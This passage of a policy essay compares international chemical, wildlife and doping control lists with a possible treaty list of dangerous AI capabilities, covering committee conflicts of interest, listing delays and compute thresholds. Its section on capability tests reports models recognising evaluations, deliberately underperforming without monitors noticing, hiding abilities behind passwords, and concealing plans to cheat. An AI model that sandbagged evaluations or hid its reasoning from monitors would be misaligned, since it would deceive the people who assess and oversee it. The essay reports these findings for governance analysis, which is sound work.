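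Biased studies do not by themselves show that committees are biased. Schäffer and colleagues do not measure whether experts with industry ties write different assessments when they work alongside people who have none. They also define a conflict as a "direct and material gain", which leaves out most people who work for campaign groups. One of the paper's authors worked at Greenpeace's laboratories. The distinction is reasonable, since a campaigner rarely profits from a ban, but governments that defend a chemical are unlikely to accept a committee that includes campaigners and excludes companies.

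Pia Kohler, a social scientist who studies environmental negotiations, examined the committees for her book *Science Advice and Global Environmental Governance* (Anthem Press) by observing meetings, interviewing insiders and analysing documents. Its chapter on endosulfan is titled "Should We Be Voting on Science?" Her methods suit questions about how members decide who counts as an expert and what counts as evidence, but are less suited to estimating how often a member's employer changes a vote.

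In 2006 Kohler wrote that negotiators had tried to represent different countries, regions and levels of wealth when filling the seats on the Stockholm and Rotterdam committees. According to Coggle's *LTW7*, a set of study notes on her article, she called for members to come from a wider variety of institutions. Regional seats cannot ensure this, because 31 members from 31 countries might all work for environment ministries.

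### Why the ozone panels used industry experts

In the 1980s, electronics companies cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, a solvent that damages the ozone layer. Engineers from companies such as AT&T and Northern Telecom joined the ozone treaty's committee on solvents and tested alternatives in their factories. They found that manufacturers could clean boards with water-based products or use a solder flux that made cleaning unnecessary. Northern Telecom had stopped using CFC-113 by early 1992. Government scientists could not easily have shown that these alternatives worked, because they did not run production lines.

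These companies bought CFC-113 rather than selling it, so they stood to lose nothing if a substitute worked. Other manufacturers could repeat the trials, which made a false claim risky. The engineers also had no vote on the limits.

Methyl bromide was harder to assess. Farmers use it to kill pests in soil before planting crops such as strawberries, and the Montreal Protocol allows exemptions for growers who have no workable alternative. Whether an alternative works depends on the local soil, pests and costs. Growers have the best information about these, and they supply much of the evidence even though they stand to gain from an exemption. The risk of capture was therefore higher than with solvents. According to Coggle's notes, governments later redesigned the expert committee because they were dissatisfied with its advice on exemptions. This does not prove that growers had captured the committee,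 since a government denied an exemption also has reason to complain.

### AI companies as experts and gatekeepers

Companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

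A university laboratory that doubts a company's data on chlorpyrifos can buy the chemical and test it. The laboratory can also pay to use a closed AI model, but only with the safeguards on and under the developer's terms. It cannot inspect the model's weights or test unreleased models. Some of the methods the panel describes for detecting whether a model is being honest require access to its internal workings. A review committee would therefore face the PFOI problem with nearly every nomination of a closed model.

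Industry experts could still help with questions like the one about solvents, such as whether a filter can stop a model from helping people make pathogens without ruining it for biologists. Several companies could test this and compare results. Banks, hospitals and security companies would be useful members of such a group because, like the electronics makers, they use the product but do not sell it.

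Developers should have less say over whether a capability is dangerous enough to list. Rival developers might expose one another's false claims, but they might also both want to keep a profitable training method off the list. A company that sells only closed models could gain from an entry that restricts open-weight models.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve three years in a personal capacity. They write a yearly summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and can add shorter briefs. Military AI is outside their remit.

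More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40, and the General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against it. An American representative criticised the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, the Inquirer reported. Ukraine, which abstained, said an expert Russia had nominated might have a conflict of interest, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

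The panel's members come from universities, companies and civil society. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the EU's scientific panel, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler. Joëlle Barral has directed research at Google DeepMind, and Silvio Savarese has been chief scientist at Salesforce. Members must disclose conflicts of interest when they apply and throughout their term, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures. The panel's first report lists members by country without naming their employers.

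No more than two members of the UN's AI panel can share a nationality or an affiliation. Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* warned that this limit could exclude leading experts. The United States and China hold four of the 40 seats, although institutions in those two countries produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models in 2025. But the limit also stops one company from filling the panel with its own staff, and an AI review committee would need a similar rule.

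The panel published its first report in July 2026. It warned of an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but may not have it until it is too late. The report represents broad agreement, and no member has to endorse every point.

The panel cannot recommend controls. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the UN says the panel will not set rules. Its work could support a risk profile like the Stockholm committee's, but the panel could not recommend a listing. It also has no power to demand data from developers.

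### Access and disclosure rules for an AI committee

A treaty could let company engineers advise the committee but not vote. Voting members would not currently work for a developer, own shares in one or receive research funding from one. Engineers would answer technical questions as invited experts and leave before the members drafted their findings. Former employees could become members after perhaps two years away from the company. Their experience would be useful because people who have never worked for a leading developer may not know how it trains its models. Members should publicly declare their interests, including any free computing time and early access to models, which academics may depend on for their research.

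The committee would also need the right to test a developer's strongest models, including unreleased ones, with the safeguards switched off. Developers should have to hand over the results of every test for the danger under review. Since 2021, European food law has required companies to notify the EU's food safety authority when they commission a safety study, so the authority can ask about any study whose results they leave out. AI developers could register formal tests for dangerous capabilities in the same way, though the rule would not cover informal experiments.

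If a developer refused access, the committee could presume that the developer's model had the ability in question until tests showed otherwise. Without that presumption, a company that expected bad results would be better off refusing.

Some evidence, such as working attack code, would have to stay secret. Members could examine it at a secure site and publish their conclusions, votes and dissents without the details. Schäffer and colleagues recommend that independent auditors check a panel's conflict-of-interest rules and its reports. Such audits would be especially useful where outsiders cannot see the evidence.

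The General Assembly encourages companies to donate to the UN panel as long as the donations are public. A committee that can restrict a company's products should not depend on voluntary donations, because a donor can threaten to stop giving. A compulsory fee on large training runs would avoid this.

Rules about members' ties to companies would not stop members from following their governments. The United States and China would each want an expert on the committee, and each might protect its leading AI developers much as India protected its endosulfan makers. If a two-thirds vote were enough to adopt a recommendation, neither country's expert could block it alone.

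## How long listing takes compared with how fast AI changes

Even a committee with independent members and full access to evidence needs time, so an AI control could be out of date before it applies to anyone. Delays occur before a government nominates a danger for listing, while the treaty's members review the nomination and decide, before the decision takes effect, and while each government changes its own law. The longest delay comes at different stages in different treaties, and speeding up a committee does little about a danger that nobody has nominated.

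### Twenty-five Stockholm listings

The Stockholm Convention's website lists 25 chemicals and groups of chemicals that the conference has added since 2009. The earlier count of 22 seems to leave out the three added in 2025. Nomination dates are incomplete, so the table measures the time from the meeting at which the review committee first considered each chemical. The dates come mainly from Earth Negotiations Bulletin's history of the committee and the UK government's *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024).

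| Chemicals | First review | Decision | Months between | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentaBDE, chlordecone, hexabromobiphenyl, lindane, PFOS | Nov 2005 | May 2009 | 42 | Aug 2010 |
| OctaBDE, pentachlorobenzene, alpha-HCH, beta-HCH | Nov 2006 | May 2009 | 30 | Aug 2010 |
| Endosulfan | Oct 2008 | Apr 2011 | 30 | Oct 2012 |
| HBCD | Oct 2009 | May 2013 | 43 | Nov 2014 |
| Hexachlorobutadiene, pentachlorophenol, polychlorinated naphthalenes | Oct 2011 | May 2015 | 43 | Dec 2016 |
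| DecaBDE | Oct 2013 | May 2017 | 43 | Dec 2018 |
| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins | Nov 2006 | May 2017 | 126 | Dec 2018 |
| Dicofol | Oct 2013 | May 2019 | 67 | Dec 2020 |
| PFOA | Oct 2015 | May 2019 | 43 | Dec 2020 |
| PFHxS | Oct 2017 | June 2022 | 56 | Nov 2023 |
| Methoxychlor, Dechlorane Plus | Oct 2019 | May 2023 | 43 | Feb 2025 |
| UV-328 | Jan 2021 | May 2023 | 28 | Feb 2025 |
| Chlorpyrifos, medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, long-chain PFCAs | Jan 2022 | May 2025 | 40 | Dec 2026 |

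The median time from the POPs Review Committee's first discussion of a chemical to the decision to list it is 42 months, and the range is 28 to 126. Counting from nomination adds several months. Switzerland nominated UV-328 in May 2020, eight months before the committee first discussed it, according to the committee's *UV 328 Risk Management Evaluation*. The European Community's proposal on endosulfan waited at least eleven months because the committee postponed it from its 2007 meeting to the next one, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 19–23 October 2015* (2015). A typical listing therefore takes about four years from nomination to decision.

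Much of this time is due to the meeting schedule. The committee meets about once a year and normally needs three meetings, one for each stage, so a review that begins one autumn can finish two autumns later. The total is about 30 months if the conference meets the following spring, and a year longer if it doesn't meet until the spring after that. Easy cases go no faster. Chlordecone, an old pesticide, took 42 months even though nobody reported still making or using it when the committee took it up.

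Hard cases can take much longer. In 2006, the committee began work on a risk profile for short-chain chlorinated paraffins, which were still widely used in products from conveyor belts to paint. It suspended that work after its 2012 meeting. A working group returned to the subject after the 2013 meeting, and the committee recommended listing in 2016.

Dropping the screening stage would presumably save a year. In 2024 two environmental chemists, Wania and McLachlan, argued that this stage had become obsolete because so many chemicals pass it, though their main worry was that countries could not implement so many listings. Scheringer, Ashta and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Correspondence on "The Stockholm Convention at a Crossroads"*. They say that screening gives the risk profile a well-defined basis, and that few weak candidates reach screening because a nomination takes so much work that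 governments check the chemical carefully beforehand. If so, part of the review happens before the official process begins.

### Before anyone makes a nomination

It is hard to say when the evidence against a chemical became good enough to act on, but for the flame retardant pentaBDE, national action gives a rough guide. The Stockholm Convention's *The 9 New POPs* reports that Japan stopped using it voluntarily in 1990, that production in the EU ceased in 1997 and that an EU ban began in 2004. Norway nominated it for listing in 2005, fifteen years after Japan stopped using it but only about a year after the treaty came into force.

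Nominations also depend on a few governments. The EU and its members made seven of the first twelve and Norway made two, according to EU Monitor, and Mexico made the other three. If none of the usual nominators is concerned about a chemical, it could go without a nomination indefinitely.

For wildlife there is a more systematic measure. Eyal Frank, an economist, and David Wilcove, an ecologist, compared two dates for each species in *Long delays in banning trade in threatened species* (2019), published in *Science*. One was when the Red List identified the species as threatened by trade. The other was when CITES protected it. Princeton University's *Delays in Banning Wildlife Trade Put Hundreds of Species at Risk* (2019) summarises the results for 958 species:

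- 28% had no CITES protection.
- 62% either waited up to 19 years for protection or were still waiting, in some cases after 24 years.
- 36% had CITES protection before the Red List included them.

The pattern was the same for the most threatened species.

The 19 and 24 years are maximums. A species that waited two years counts towards the 62% just as one that waited 19 does, so Princeton's headline claim that two-thirds wait about two decades or more goes too far. The Red List date is also an imperfect starting point, because CITES protected some species before they appeared on the Red List. Princeton suggests that CITES members had information the Red List's compilers lacked, or that the compilers were short of staff. Another possible reason is that members sometimes list whole groups, such as orchids, including many species that nobody has assessed individually.

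The choice of species may also exaggerate the delay, because any species that CITES protected early enough to end the threat from trade may never have entered the sample. Even so, the study is good evidence that governments often go years without acting on published scientific warnings. Once a government proposes a species, members can list it in about eight months.

The delay was even longer for Novichok nerve agents, at about 26 years from the first public warnings to a proposal to list them. A faster procedure would not have helped, because Western governments had deliberately kept quiet about the agents.

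### After the vote

A listing under the Stockholm Convention takes effect 16 to 21 months after the conference that adopts it. This delay consists of a fixed one-year wait and the time the UN takes to notify the parties, which was under four months in 2009 and more than nine after the 2023 conference. None of the notification time was used for scientific review or negotiation.

National ratification can add far more time. Canada, like South Korea, accepts each new listing separately. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to Annexes A and C of the Stockholm Convention* (2022) shows that the 2011 listing of endosulfan bound Canada only from 1 August 2022, nearly ten years after it took effect for most members. Listings from 2015, 2017 and 2019 began to bind Canada on the same day. The practical delay for endosulfan was shorter, because Canadian regulators had ended its use by the end of 2016.

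Governments can also act before a treaty listing takes effect. The EU added PFOS to its own law on 24 August 2010, according to its chemicals agency, ECHA. The treaty listing took effect two days later.

| Case | Evidence to nomination | Nomination to decision | Decision to effect | National law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Convention, listings since 2009 | 15 years for pentaBDE, counting from Japan's halt | About 4 years | 16 to 21 months | Two days early in the EU (PFOS), almost ten years late in Canada (endosulfan) |
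| CITES | Over 20 years for some species | At least 5 months | Usually 90 days | Many national laws fall short of the treaty |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Novichok agents | About 26 years | 13 months | 6 months | Varies |
| 1961 drug convention, two nitazenes listed in 2026 | 2 to 4 years before expert review | 5 months from that review | 2 months | Sometimes earlier, as in China |

Under all of these treaties except the Stockholm Convention, the longest wait clearly comes before nomination. Under Stockholm, the longest predictable delay is the review, though a late ratification can take longer.

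### The anti-doping list

Listing is much faster in sport. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and the Olympic movement run jointly, revises its list of prohibited drugs and methods every year. Its experts prepare a draft, sports bodies and governments comment over the summer, and WADA's executive committee approves the final version in September. It takes effect on 1 January.

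WADA can add a substance that meets two of three criteria: it could improve performance, it could harm the athlete, or its use violates the "spirit of sport". WADA does not have to prove that the substance has harmed anyone. Many entries also cover substances with a similar chemical structure or biological effect, and one general entry covers drugs that no health authority has approved for human use.

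Governments accept changes to the World Anti-Doping Agency's (WADA) Prohibited List through UNESCO's 2005 convention against doping in sport, which includes the list as an annex. When WADA changes the list, UNESCO notifies the member states, which have 45 days to object. The change is adopted unless two-thirds of them object, and it takes effect 45 days after a second notice, though any state can opt out. Silence counts both towards adopting the change and as consent to be bound by it, so a proposal cannot fail because governments are too busy to deal with it. Under the Stockholm Convention, silence counts as consent only after three-fourths of the voting parties have adopted a listing.

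This speed has led to mistakes. WADA banned meldonium, a heart drug, from January 2016, and more than a hundred athletes tested positive within months. Many said they had stopped taking it before the ban. WADA did not know how long traces stayed in the body, and in April it had to issue guidance that spared some of the athletes punishment. A slower review might have established this before the ban took effect.

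A ban can take years to start even when the list is updated every year. WADA began monitoring the painkiller tramadol in 2012, approved a ban in 2022 and applied it from January 2024.

Several conditions allow WADA to revise its list of banned substances every year. Athletes accept the rules to compete, so a sports federation can suspend them without waiting for a parliament to act. Few companies depend on selling to athletes, and athletes who need a banned drug for medical reasons can apply for an exemption. Laboratories can test for most of the substances, and WADA can correct a bad entry the next year.

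An AI treaty would lack most of these. A listing could cost a developer billions of dollars, and governments want some of the same capabilities for their armed forces. But drafters could copy the fixed yearly date and the monitoring stage, in which WADA collects data on a substance before deciding whether to ban it. They might also find a substitute for the athlete's agreement, such as letting companies buy advanced chips only if they accept the current list.

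### What four years means for AI

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued for *t* months, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6). In March 2025, METR had estimated a doubling every seven months, based on the previous six years, so the table includes both rates.

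| Length of procedure | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth | Doublings at 7 months | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (a fast CITES listing) | 2.2 | 5-fold | 1.1 | 2-fold |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10-fold | 1.7 | 3-fold |
| 20 months (Novichok, proposal to effect) | 5.6 | 47-fold | 2.9 | 7-fold |
| 4 years (a typical Stockholm review) | 13.3 | 10,000-fold | 6.9 | 116-fold |

The bottom row shows how far the evidence in a nomination could lag behind current models by the time of the vote. Even at the slower rate, members would be deciding on test results from models far weaker than those in use. The row is not a forecast, however. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours, and multiplying that by 10,000 gives about 135 years of full-time work. Nobody has tasks of that length to test a model on, and it is unclear what completing one would mean. The rate has also changed before,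 and it could slow if money or computing power runs short.

Time horizon also measures ability at long software tasks, not danger. An entry for models that can break into company networks would still make sense after models had become much better at it, because the danger would remain. But the tests would need replacing, and the control might no longer achieve much. A more useful deadline may be the time it takes for a capability to reach open-weight models, since nobody can recall those. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated this lag at six to seven months for hacking. Even the fast CITES procedure in the table would take longer than that.

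### Can other controls cover the wait?

Defenders of slow listing can reply that a thorough review does no harm if other rules apply in the meantime. These could be interim controls, generic definitions that already cover new variants, or standing thresholds that apply automatically to any model that crosses them.

Interim controls can be imposed very quickly. The American restriction on two Anthropic models began three days after their release and lasted 18 days, and emergency changes under the MIRI draft treaty would lapse after thirty days without approval. If officials kept renewing an interim control throughout a four-year Stockholm-style review, developers would spend that time under a restriction that no committee had endorsed. The temporary American class ban on fentanyl-related substances was prolonged in much the same way. Interim controls therefore work best with a review that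 takes months.

Generic definitions save more time, because a new variant needs no new entry. The Stockholm entry for PFHxS, for example, also covers its related compounds. To help regulators apply such entries, the review committee keeps what Earth Negotiations Bulletin calls a "living list" of the substances they cover, including some that chemists cannot yet make. The committee can update these indicative lists without amending the treaty. An AI committee could keep a similar list of models that meet a definition, and add new ones within weeks. But somebody has to write the definition first, and British advisers and ministers took two and a half years to get one for nitazenes into law.

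A standing threshold applies from the first day, without anyone having to nominate a model. The EU, for example, presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, then after four years a developer could match a model trained at the EU's threshold with 1/81 of the compute, or about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Members would have to keep lowering the threshold, and if each change took four years, it would always be far too high. Scheduled yearly cuts would avoid this, but could eventually catch many harmless models.

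The reply is therefore fairly strong for dangers that governments can describe in advance, such as help with making a pathogen. They can write the definition and threshold into the treaty at the start and let the committee take longer over details and exemptions. The reply is much weaker for a danger that nobody expected. No definition would cover it, a compute threshold might cover it only by luck, and an interim control would start only once an official had noticed the problem and was willing to act. For such a danger, the wait before nomination matters most, and a faster review would not shorten it. A treaty could let its own experts make nominations, as the World Health Organization can for drugs, and require them to examine new test results and incident reports every few months.

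## What an AI control list could name

Before experts can nominate an AI danger, a treaty has to specify what kinds of things can be listed. An entry could name a capability, such as helping novices make a biological weapon, or it could name particular models, a training method or an amount of training compute. Drafters can compare these options by asking whether someone outside the company can identify the listed thing, whether they can check for it before it causes harm, how easily a developer can avoid the entry, and how much harmless work the entry would restrict.

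### Company thresholds as draft entries

The leading developers have already written capability thresholds into their voluntary safety policies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that such policies were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, so a treaty committee would probably start from them too. The table compares the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's framework as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

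| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None stated |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team | Develop weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, without one of the few hundred top specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
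| OpenAI, "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, first level | People with low to medium resources | Cause extra harm on a severe scale in set scenarios | No fixed year |

Using a fixed year as the baseline prevents a series of small advances from going uncontrolled. If an entry instead compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, every model might add only a little to the last one, and none would cross the threshold even as the total help grew.

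The rest of the wording is loose. "Significantly help" and "meaningful assistance" are not quantified, and Anthropic accepts that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The thresholds also change more often than most treaties could revise their entries. Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026. It revised the one for automated AI research in April and July, and admitted that this one had been hard to define precisely. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI is replacing its whole framework.

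### How reliable the capability tests are

The evidence on biology depends heavily on the kind of test. In 2025 researchers published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to match their specialties, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. But that summer a research group called Active Site ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks like those involved in producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the numbers were too small to support firm conclusions.

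A committee with both results in front of it could reasonably vote either way. Anthropic and OpenAI both acted before they had proof. Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold. OpenAI told Axios that it expected upcoming models to reach its high-risk level for biology, according to Fortune (2025). In July it treated ChatGPT agent as having reached that level, without definitive evidence. A treaty's drafters would have to decide whether "cannot rule out" is enough for a listing, because most of the evidence a committee sees is likely to be of that kind.

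Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy updates that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In December 2024 Palisade Research reported a score of 95% on a set of high-school hacking problems, compared with 29% and 72% in earlier tests. It used ordinary prompting, tools and repeated attempts, though newer models account for some of the gain.

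On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model met the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. That threshold covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. By 1 September, OpenAI had run more evaluations and concluded that Astra did meet it, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. So a low score is weak evidence of safety unless the testers have tried as hard as an attacker would.

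Models can also tell when they are being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one transcript from a test and one from real use, would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognises a test could behave differently in it, and developers may not notice. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without its monitors catching it. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so this doesn't show that Astra underperforms of its own accord, but it does show that a developer who wanted to stay off a control list could probably do so by having its model underperform.

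Fine-tuning is a partial remedy. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that fine-tuning on a few good examples often brought the ability back. Testers need access to the weights, or at least to fine-tuning, to do this. OpenAI's practice suggests that companies can let outsiders in. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four outside organisations have been assessing its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring since November, at OpenAI's invitation and from a secure environment on its premises.

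### Named models

An entry that names a specific model is the easiest kind to apply. Customs officers, customers and cloud companies can see whether a product is on the list, and the entry restricts almost no harmless products along with that model.

A list of named models has very poor coverage, partly because developers can rename or modify a model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025. No committee could review them one at a time. A model also has to exist before anyone can name it, so a named entry can prevent harm only if the developer has to notify the committee before release. Names are more useful as a guide to what another entry covers, as in the Stockholm committee's indicative lists.

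### Experiments of concern

Biologists have tried to list methods that could be dangerous. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile added a gene to the mousepox virus and found that the altered virus killed even some vaccinated mice. A committee of the US National Research Council discussed the case in its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, and listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", including those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to drugs or more transmissible, or help it escape detection. The committee proposed that reviewers examine such experiments before they began, but it did not propose banning them, because people who develop vaccines and drugs sometimes need to do them.

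The seven categories mostly describe outcomes rather than techniques, because the same laboratory methods can weaken a virus or strengthen it. A 2012 American policy made them easier to apply by requiring review only when an experiment involved both a listed outcome and one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order has its own list of seven outcomes and applies where they could have significant consequences for society. Officials missed the deadline, so the government was still revising which research to restrict more than twenty years after the report.

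It seems the basic techniques for training AI cannot be sorted by how dangerous they are. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, works the same way whether the tasks are algebra problems or attacks on a network. A list entry naming it would cover nearly every modern chatbot.

The training data is easier to separate. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The resulting models knew much less about the subject but were about as capable in other areas. This remained true through 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, although the models could still use such information if somebody put it in the prompt. A list could therefore name kinds of data, or kinds of task that developers may not reward models for doing, much as the 2012 policy named pathogens.

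A few training practices also look dangerous in themselves. OpenAI researchers showed in March 2025 that penalising a model for writing down its plans to cheat taught it to hide the plans and go on cheating. This kind of penalty could be an entry, perhaps in a tier that requires only review.

But many dangerous results will be surprises, like the mousepox virus, whose makers were working on pest control. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Nobody would have listed those environments beforehand. Inspectors would depend on training records, because a finished model carries few reliable traces of how its developer trained it.

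### What training compute still predicts

Compute is the only one of the four that anyone can calculate before training starts. For most language models it is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text and *D* is the number of pieces of text, called tokens, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's line. An inspector can check the figure against the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

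Training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in early December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, often far less, including some that had advanced the frontier. The abandoned American entry on model weights would have missed these models because its threshold was 10²⁶.

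Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability. In January 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen model on 1,000 worked answers from a Google model, and it beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which is under 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about a millionth of the compute needed to reach any threshold now in law. Developers can also shift computation from training to when the model is used. OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a reasoning test in December 2024, and 88% when it used 172 times as much compute per task.

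*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) listed whether compute governance is viable as an open research question. Six months later, Scher co-wrote the MIRI draft treaty, which relies on compute governance.

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a different number. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends comparing models by how well they predict text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. If a model gives each actual next token the probability *p*, then

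loss = average of −ln *p*, and perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so a lower score is better. Perplexity improves with better algorithms as well as more chips, which is why one commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred it to measuring compute alone.

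Anthropic's chief science officer replied twelve days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss does not register anything a model learns from reinforcement learning afterwards. The figures he cited, as reported by 凤凰网科技, are hard to get around:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index of overall ability |
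|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1's | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan adds that a developer could make its model's loss look worse with almost no downside. He also says a limit might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. He works for a competitor, but the models in the table have been public, so others can test his ranking.

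Both numbers are more useful for ruling models out than for identifying dangerous ones, because neither measures danger in any particular field. A small model trained from scratch on little compute is very unlikely to be at the frontier in any field, though one distilled from a stronger model might be.

### Four entries for one hazard

Suppose a committee wants to control models that could help someone make a biological weapon. It might draft these entries:

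- **Capability:** any model that, with its safeguards removed, makes people with basic biology training much more successful at the main steps towards a mass-casualty weapon than they would be with the tools of 2023.
- **Model:** three named models that have failed such a test.
- **Method:** training a general-purpose model on specified data about making pathogens more dangerous, or rewarding it for success at such work.
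- **Compute:** any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or more than 10²³ if the data is mainly biological sequences. (President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, used the lower figure for such models.)

| Entry | Can an outsider identify it? | Can anyone check before harm? | How could a developer avoid it? | What harmless work does it catch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Only with deep access to the model | Yes, if the tests work | Hide the ability during tests | Some very good biology assistants |
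| Model | Yes, by name | Only if the developer gives notice before release | Release a new version | Very little |
| Method | Only from training records | Yes, if the developer declares the training | Use ordinary biology texts that teach much of the same material | Some vaccine and drug research |
| Compute | Roughly, from chips and running time | Yes, before training | Distill, train more efficiently or spend more compute in use | Most large models |

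The capability entry is the only one that targets the danger directly, but it depends on the least reliable measurement. Because it refers to novices, it could also miss a specialised protein-design model that might help an expert a great deal but a beginner not at all. This is presumably why Anthropic has a separate threshold for well-funded teams. The compute entry's lower figure would cover some of these specialised models, but also many that are used only for useful science.

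### Compute as a trigger for testing

These weaknesses are different enough that a combination should do better. Compute could decide which models get tested, and test results could decide which ones get controlled:

1. A developer registers any training run above the compute threshold before it starts.
2. Independent testers examine the model during training and before release, with its safeguards off and with permission to fine-tune it.
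3. If they cannot rule out the listed capability, interim controls apply. The developer must secure the weights and may not publish them.
4. If they confirm the capability, the full entry applies.
5. The testers repeat the examination after a large improvement.

Anthropic once had a trigger like the one in the last step. Its October 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (raw compute adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of other improvements. OpenAI proposed something similar for the industry on 30 November 2026. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), perplexity and other tests would show when a model had reached a threshold, and its developer would then have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going further. OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should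 be.

The main benefit of the compute step is fewer false alarms. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If testers applied it to all 200,000 text models on Hugging Face, they would flag about 20,000 harmless models, which would make the dangerous ones hard to find. If only 100 models exceed the compute threshold and five of those are dangerous, the same test flags four dangerous models and nine or ten harmless ones, few enough for a committee to examine properly. The percentages are invented, but any fallible test will behave this way when dangerous models are rare.

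The tests still miss one of the five dangerous models. Any dangerous model below the threshold would also escape control, and distillation makes such models more likely over time. The treaty would need another way to cover them, like the European Commission's power to designate models below its own threshold. The combination makes testing affordable but no more accurate, and a 20% miss rate is too high for a danger on this scale.

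### No half-life for AI

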